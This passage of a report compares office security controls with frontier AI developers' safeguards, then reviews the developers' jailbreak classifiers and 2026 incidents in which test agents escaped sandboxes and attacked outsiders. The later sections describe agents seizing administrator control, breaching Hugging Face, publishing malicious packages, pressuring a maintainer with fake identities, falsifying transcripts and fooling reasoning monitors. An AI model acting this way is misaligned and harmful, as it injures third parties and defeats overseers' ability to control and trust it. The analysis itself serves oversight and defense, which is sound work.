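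The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service, and accounts with the extra protection may have belonged to more careful organizations. One part of the study largely avoids the second problem by looking at 7,861 cases in which attackers already had the password to a protected account and tried to use it. The extra step stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed more often (1.66%) than an authenticator app (about 1%).

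Marsh McLennan's 1.44 doesn't contradict this, because an attacker who wants to get into a firm needs only one account. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, each with the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated:

| Accounts with multi-factor authentication | Expected number taken over | Chance that attackers take over at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 44% |
| All | 0.08 | 8% |

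Protecting 95% of the accounts prevents 94% of the takeovers, but still leaves the firm with a 44% chance of at least one. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 50 unprotected accounts. The real chance may be higher, because attackers look for such gaps. The calculation illustrates the problem but does not predict losses, because it treats accounts as independent and many takeovers never lead to a claim.

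Attackers can also get in without logging in, such as through a flaw in software that the firm hasn't updated. Skilled attackers can sometimes defeat the extra step too. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour cite, a prompt on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but 76% of targeted ones. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has seen attackers turn to such methods in its claims data, according to Insurance Portal. By contrast, more than 97% of the attacks on accounts that Microsoft sees are crude password guessing, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. This helps explain why Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still puts the protection at over 99%.

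Almost every firm now has some multi-factor authentication, so how well a firm uses it is a better guide to its security than whether it has it. In Marsh's 2025 data, firms whose multi-factor authentication resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions. Similarly, each additional 25% of computers covered by security software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach.

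How a firm implements a control thus seems to matter more than whether it has adopted it, which is also Woods and Seymour's main conclusion. This makes the contrast between technical safeguards and administrative controls less sharp, because technical safeguards also depend on people. Someone has to find the last 50 accounts and install the updates. But that work falls to a few administrators whose job it is, rather than to thousands of busy employees.

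### What the hierarchy would mean for workplace AI

The five levels were made for physical hazards, but they fit AI tools fairly well. Here is one way to apply them to the employee with the confidential contract, and to an AI agent that works in a firm's systems:

| Level | Confidential contract | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Let only staff who need the contract open it | Don't use an agent for the task |
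| Substitute | Provide an approved chatbot with safe data terms | Use an ordinary program that does only this task |
| Engineer | Block uploads to other chatbots | Let the agent read records but not delete them |
| Administer | Teach the rule and check the logs | Have a person approve risky actions |
| Protect | Have her remove names and prices before pasting | Have staff keep their own copies |

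Under safe data terms, the provider usually promises not to train its models on the firm's data, to limit how long it keeps the data, and not to share it. An approved chatbot with such terms is probably the best first step, because it lets the employee finish her work. Netskope's records suggest that many people switch to approved chatbots, but the records don't show whether leaks caused less harm. Few customers can check whether the provider keeps its promises.

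CDC warns that a substitute can bring new risks. If a firm connects its approved chatbot to all of its files, an employee might get an answer based on a contract that she isn't allowed to see. Limiting access to those who need it would help, and is one of 12 priority safeguards in *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research center at Indiana University. Three of the 12 are forms of multi-factor authentication and none is training. But the list is only a rough guide. CACR scored safeguards by how many of three sources supported them, and prompt software updates, which did well in Woods and Seymour's review, didn't make the top 12.

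Blocking uploads has a clear technical rationale, but its effect on leaks seems to be untested. The block doesn't cover employees' phones, which leaves a gap like the 50 unprotected accounts. A block on its own also makes work harder, which CDC says a good engineering control shouldn't do.

Restricting what agents can do has the strongest logic of the three but the least direct evidence. An agent without permission to delete records can't delete them by mistake or on an attacker's hidden instructions, unless it gains wider access some other way. Microsoft recommends strict limits on access for agents as well as people, but a vendor's recommendation isn't test evidence. The closest evidence is Marsh McLennan's figure of 2.92 for managing administrator rights on staff computers, which concerns human users and has all the weaknesses of a single-variable comparison.

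Microsoft reported in 2025 that many organizations' multi-factor authentication doesn't cover the accounts that software uses to log in, so accounts used by AI agents could also go unprotected. An agent that works through an employee's own account can do whatever the employee can. A separate account with few permissions avoids that but makes the agent less useful.

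## How far do frontier safety frameworks rely on the same controls?

Frontier safety frameworks include staff training, written rules and monitoring, though developers sometimes use these terms for quite different things. The frameworks also rely on technical safeguards much more than a typical office does. The companies that develop the strongest models can change how those models behave, which an ordinary employer can't do, although it can block a chatbot or limit which files an AI agent may open.

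GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, sorts developers' defenses against misuse into five practices: filtering the model's training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring, controlling access, and testing before release. It omits staff training only because it covers technical safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also left organizational security, governance and safety culture out of its report on common mitigations. Finding out how much developers depend on people therefore requires reading the frameworks themselves.

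### The current frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates AI research. That version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules. The published version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI has since announced more safeguards in separate posts, including *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

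Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework names "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and recommends a level of security for each. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company must also make a safety case before general release, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. xAI's August 2025 framework set a target that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Both companies have since published fuller versions, so these details may have changed.

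### Commitments, goals and recommendations

A statement in a safety framework can be a promise, a hope or advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic separates these more clearly than most developers. Its policy distinguishes plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" that it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

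Some of Anthropic's plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on and says "are not hard commitments". In February 2026, it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its misuse filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It reported meeting that goal in October, three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

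OpenAI mostly describes what it does now, without promising to keep doing it the same way. In the table, "practice" means this kind of description. The table covers both companies' frameworks, plus OpenAI's November post and Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 safety reports where they add detail.

| Safeguard | Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training and insider-risk programs | Administrative | Required by its 2025 security standard; version 3.4 has no rule on staff training | Practice: screening and regular training |
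| Sign-offs | Administrative | Commitment: the chief executive and a responsible officer approve each risk report | Commitment: leaders approve or reject advisers' recommendations, with board oversight |
| Usage policy for customers | Administrative | Separate document; quick action on violations is a recommendation | Separate document |
| Monitoring of customers | Mixed | Commitment: keep looking for ways around the filters | Practice: automated detection, human review and investigations |
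| Monitoring of staff and internal agents | Mixed | Goal: log all critical AI development and have AI analyze the logs | Practice: watch for unusual activity |
| Access limits | Technical | Commitment: only vetted customers get exemptions from filters. Recommendation: limits that bind even the chief executive | Practice: several people must approve access to weights |
| Weight security | Technical | Commitment: at least the 2025 level. Recommendation: resist well-resourced attackers once models are more dangerous | Practice: encryption, logging and access controls |
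| Network isolation | Technical | Practice: limits on outgoing data, and isolated test environments | Practice: model training without internet access |
| Filtered training data | Technical | No commitment in version 3.4 | Not in the governance framework |
| Automatic blocks and halts | Technical | Commitment: filters that block dangerous answers | Practice: work stops if a model reaches the internet |

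Anthropic makes its firmest promises about who signs off on decisions and how it stops customers from getting help with weapons. Its promises about monitoring its own staff and AI agents are weaker. It can change or weaken a safeguard described in a risk report, but it has committed to tracking and disclosing any such change.

The practices in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may be more binding than the word "practice" suggests, because California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and this is the one OpenAI uses to meet that requirement. Its *Preparedness Framework* is a separate document. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. The best-known promises may therefore not be the ones a court could enforce.

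### A written rule switches the safeguards on

Many of the technical safeguards depend on an administrative decision that a model has reached a certain capability level. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a "High" capability level before releasing a model that reaches it. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

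In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. It had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards than OpenAI would have needed if it had judged the model less capable.

Under its governance framework, OpenAI considers tests, attacks by experts and other evidence when it makes such decisions, but ultimately relies on "a holistic judgment". It says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This caution makes a wrong decision less dangerous, but executives with a product to sell still make the decision.

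### How the layers fit together: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two groups of safeguards, one meant to stop customers from misusing the model and the other to prevent theft of its weights.

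Suppose someone with a biology degree opens an account and asks Claude for help with a biological weapon. He meets several layers:

1. The usage policy forbids it, which he probably knows and certainly doesn't care about.
2. Anthropic has trained the model to refuse such requests. He may get past this with a jailbreak, a prompt that persuades a model to disregard its limits.
3. Separate AI models called classifiers read his prompts and Claude's answers as the conversation happens, and block a narrow range of dangerous material.
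4. Other software examines conversations afterwards. It has more time and computing power, so it performs better, but it can't stop an answer that he has already received.
5. When Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks.

To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those that were forbidden, those that were clearly allowed, and those that were allowed but close to forbidden ones. It then had AI write example conversations of each type and trained the classifiers on them. The third type matters because a classifier trained only on conversations about weapons and cooking recipes might block an ordinary virology student's questions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

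The fifth layer works similarly. An AI model writes many variations of a few observed jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block inputs like them. The company's research found that this worked well against similar jailbreaks and less well against different ones. Anthropic learns about new jailbreaks from its monitoring, from researchers it pays to find them, and from firms that watch public forums and black markets.

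The layers are meant mainly to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the protections reliably. Experts told Anthropic that AI would contribute to these weapons mostly by helping with long processes that take repeated interactions, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. This also makes late detection more valuable than it is for a leaked contract. If someone needs months of help with a weapon, closing their account after a week may still stop them in time.

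In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described one way to arrange the later checks. A small, cheap model would scan conversations, a stronger model would examine anything suspicious, and people would handle cases that needed human judgment. Like any two-stage check, this needs models that make different mistakes, which is harder to ensure when one company trained both.

Some scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology, so Anthropic can exempt an organization from parts of the filter after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has obeyed the usage policy. Anthropic still monitors these customers and can switch the filter back on. As with the ChatGPT exception at CISA, a technical safeguard then depends on somebody's judgment about who should be exempt.

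### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own computers without the classifiers. Anthropic considered six ways an attacker might get the weights: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins, cloud systems, wider permissions for an account that already has some access, and copying the data out. It reported more than 100 new security controls.

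One of Anthropic's security controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers, so the figures here are invented. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would stretch that to about 28 hours, and a limit of one megabyte a second to almost 12 days. This gives the security team more time to notice the theft, though the limit doesn't stop it by itself. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

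Another control requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. The employee must use a physical security key and give a reason for the request, and the access expires automatically. The system can enforce the approval but can't ensure that the approver considers the request carefully. If colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit, this control protects better against a stolen account than against a malicious employee.

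Anthropic's report names phishing as a way to steal employees' passwords. To protect staff computers, it highlights software that lets only approved programs run and tools that detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also requires hardware keys for logging in. These measures can help even after an employee has clicked a phishing link. The report mentions mandatory staff training only in an appendix that reprints the older ASL-2 security standard, on which the new measures build. The phishing trials found little benefit from training, so it is sensible to give technical controls priority.

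Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to protect model weights from "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders who had that access or could request it for a limited time, as well as state hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic explained that it worried mainly about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. That reasoning may be right for weapons, but the standard still excluded the employees who could do the most damage.

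The standard also called for 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. Like the completion rate of a training course, this figure shows that the company put something in place but not how well it works.

### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or replace them with something at least as strong, but it no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need. It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing the weights. Anthropic found fixed lists "overly rigid", which is a fair complaint when the technology changes quickly, but outsiders can check a list much more easily than an argument.

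Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one must discuss how effective the safeguards are. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses the danger that the company's own models might work against it. The report makes eight main claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that expected harm from known problems is low. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment, which is unusual for a report on whether Claude can be trusted.

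The ASL-3 report was mostly about two kinds of outsiders, malicious customers and thieves. The 2026 documents also deal at length with AI systems inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same shift across the industry. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices used to manage them. AISI can only advise, and says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

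OpenAI's recent measures follow the same shift. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced work to secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's November post divides safeguards into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. Models are trained without internet access, and if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

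The automatic stop is a technical safeguard, but the 35-second halt is partly administrative because it starts when someone gives the order. If a person takes 20 minutes to read an alert and decide to halt the model, it keeps running for 20 minutes and 35 seconds after the alert.

OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of cases where a model misbehaved. The company has begun to use parts of the method, but it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants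 will be hard.

### Where the controls resemble those in an office

Staff training at AI developers is much like staff training at banks. OpenAI screens employees and contractors and trains them regularly, but its framework sets no standard for what they should learn or do differently afterwards. Anthropic's 2024 plans included teaching employees about insider risk and encouraging them to report it. This training has a clearer purpose than a general security course, because colleagues may notice things that software doesn't detect.

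Customer usage policies are another familiar control. A policy won't dissuade someone who wants a weapon, but it gives the developer clear grounds for closing their account.

Human review of flagged activity has the same problem with false alarms as office monitoring, because dangerous requests are rare. But developers have an advantage over most employers because they can see both sides of every conversation on their own service.

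The closest resemblance is in governance. Anthropic must keep a senior officer responsible for the policy, let staff report violations anonymously, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Most of these requirements are similar to items on the US Sentencing Commission's list for an effective compliance program. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses what Anthropic calls "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In Michael Power's terms, this is an audit of the system of control rather than of the work itself.

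Outside experts may also review the risk reports, including their reasoning and their estimates of risk. That is a better test, but Anthropic has to arrange a review only when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

### Where only the words are the same

Model training changes the system itself. Employees can close a lesson after ten seconds or forget it when they are rushed, but neither happens with a model. By the definition used here, training a model to refuse is a technical safeguard, and so is filtering dangerous material out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Evidence that staff courses do little is therefore not evidence that model training does little.

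But model training is less predictable than a machine guard, which either covers the blade or doesn't. A trained model refuses harmful requests most of the time but may comply with a prompt that nobody has tried before. This is one reason Anthropic puts separate classifiers around the model.

"Monitoring" is ambiguous too. Anthropic describes its classifiers as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, but they block answers without waiting for a person. That makes them technical safeguards, unlike later checks that someone has to act on. In its August risk report, Anthropic makes a similar distinction for the AI systems it uses internally, listing checks after the fact under one heading and safeguards that can block an action, such as isolated environments, code review and blocking classifiers, under another. Code review is a mixed case, since the reviewer may be a person, a model or both.

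Developers have also widened the meaning of "insider" to include AI systems. OpenAI lists staff screening and training under insider threats, alongside running models in sandboxes (isolated environments with restricted outside connections). Anthropic's logging goal covers suspicious behavior by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Treating AI systems as insiders is useful for deciding what to protect but less useful for choosing controls, because models can't attend insider-risk courses and the threat of dismissal is unlikely to affect them as it does staff.

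Monitoring may also become less effective as AI agents grow more capable. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which the company describes as mostly exploratory, a model at the second tier can reliably evade many detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. Anthropic warns that once AI can do most of the research behind a risk assessment, much of the evidence may be suspect because the AI could have manipulated it. This problem has no real equivalent in an office, where staff may learn to avoid a web filter but don't write the security team's reports.

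### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company:

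- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether its models reach them
- chooses safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased weights
- responds to serious incidents
- manages risks from its own use of its models

The company must then follow the framework, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

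SB 53 therefore requires a company to describe how it judges its safeguards, but sets no standard for them. A developer could comply with modest safeguards if it described them accurately and applied them as described. The law does make it riskier to publish a policy and ignore it, a kind of decoupling for which workplace surveys offer tentative evidence. It also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, provides that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

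The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing and following it is a recognized way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess severe risks, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and hold a model back or add safeguards if its risk exceeds that level. The code mentions filtered training data, model training and monitoring as possible safeguards. Its security provisions are much like OpenAI's list and include background checks, staff training on insider threats, and sandboxes to keep models from copying themselves out.

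The code requires more evidence than SB 53 does. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, and the developer must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. In many cases, outside evaluators must test the model too. But resisting every jailbreak in a test is still only a proxy outcome, like a low click rate on simulated phishing.

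Neither the law nor the code requires a developer to show that its safeguards have reduced incidents. Requiring this for catastrophes would be unreasonable, because it would mean waiting for enough of them to compare. Smaller failures are more common, and both California and the EU require developers to report serious ones. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the reports it receives every year. These summaries could show whether serious incidents become more or less frequent, if developers notice and report them.

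## How have these controls performed at AI developers?

The evidence on developers' controls so far comes mainly from the developers' own tests and from a series of incidents in 2026, when models attacked real organizations during security tests. The controls look much more effective in the developers' own tests than in the incidents, partly because the people running the security tests had deliberately switched off some safeguards beforehand. California won't publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

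### Classifiers that block dangerous answers

Some of the most detailed results concern the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on a successor:

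| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Time people spent attacking it | Over 3,000 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | No attack got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more than the model alone | One fortieth of a simpler design that checks every full exchange |

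The first column combines results from two systems. People spent those 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The refusal and cost figures are for a later version, which Anthropic invited the public to attack for a week in February 2025. Four participants got it to answer all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

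The first version judged answers without looking at the prompts, but an answer can look harmless until you know the question. The successor reads both together. To save money, it first screens exchanges with classifiers that use little compute, then passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system stops 500 of every million requests. Some of those requests presumably deserved refusal, so the number of false refusals may be lower.

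These are good results, but they are proxy outcomes. An attack could fail to get all eight answers and still get some of them, and a determined attacker may be more patient than a paid tester. The tests also can't measure how many people the classifiers have stopped from making a weapon, and the number who would make one is probably very small with or without the classifiers.

### Misuse that developers find afterwards

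Anthropic's blocking classifiers cover a narrow range of topics, so the company also has to look for misuse that has already happened. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and closed the group's accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

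Monitoring probably limited the damage in this case but didn't prevent it. Reports like this one cover only the misuse that a developer found, so they can't show how much the developer missed. Outside testing in 2026 found gaps in the coverage of developers' monitoring for their internal agents.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

Developers test models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking to see what the model can do without them, which makes the remaining safeguards more important. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during such tests.

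| Tester | What it relied on | What went wrong | Delay before it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A test network with no internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Up to seven months |
| OpenAI | Isolated sandboxes | Agents got out through a shared internal service, and staff didn't stop the tests after early warnings | About nine days from the start of the break-in |
| AISI | The models' training and general security monitoring | AISI allowed internet access and had no monitoring built to watch the tests live | Up to three days |

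In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That fits Anthropic and AISI better than OpenAI, whose monitoring did raise an alarm.

### Anthropic: nobody checked the connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during these tests. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic could initially contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

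In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into that company's database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, a January break-in that staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Evidence of it had been in the logs for seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Before the summer, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

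In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has since added several more:

- A classifier watches for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person.
- Testers confirm that the network is closed before each evaluation.
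- Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts that might be wrong.
- Testers check that a task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task as intended often look for another way.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place. It now asks every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the practices.

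### Would better instructions have been enough?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

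The company reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the target was real grew clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Clearer limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on them to stop Mythos 5.

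Newer models behaved better in a replica of the exercise, but Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that they were in a simulation. That was true of the replica, so it's unclear what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught them, and the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But the monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations has to judge whether they are true.

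### OpenAI: early warnings didn't stop the tests

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents could still install software through a shared internal service, and they found flaws in it that let them exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access.
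2. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff linked it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
3. On July 5, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7.
4. From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
5. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack.
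6. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the attack.

So OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. Different people had seen parts of the problem, but the information didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests.

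The test itself made things worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some tasks may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

One of OpenAI's new technical restrictions and procedures directly addresses what happened in June. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas previously they needed a reason to stop it. This is a clear improvement in principle, but if most alerts are false, the rule will interrupt a lot of harmless research, and staff may be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

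OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, which makes the claim less reassuring. An earlier warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

Instructions to models seemed to help in one experiment. When OpenAI ran the models with the standard instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

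METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except for redactions noted in the report. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside METR's scope, so the account of why staff let the tests continue relies mostly on what OpenAI said.

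### AISI: a stranger caught the malicious code

AISI deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that safety-trained models needed such an instruction.

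Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

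Human review worked here after AISI had left out or switched off several technical safeguards. The maintainer was reviewing a specific piece of code and could reject it, which is easier than finding one bad event among a million. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured, which led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replicas of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

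AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access in a test, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is the same reason a machine guard ranks above an instruction to be careful.

### Have developers kept to their own frameworks?

Most of the lapses that developers have admitted to are small. In October 2024, when Anthropic revised its year-old policy, it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and might have tested some abilities too weakly. It judged the added risk minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders had little means of checking for larger lapses.

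In other cases, it's hard to prove that a company broke a promise because the company also decides what the promise means. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

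Companies can also change a commitment before it applies. About a week before its ASL-3 protections took effect in May 2025, Anthropic added an exception to the ASL-3 security standard for the insiders with the most access. The exception made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic then met it.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy went further. Besides the promise to pause, GovAI identifies several other changes:

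| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from state hackers | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
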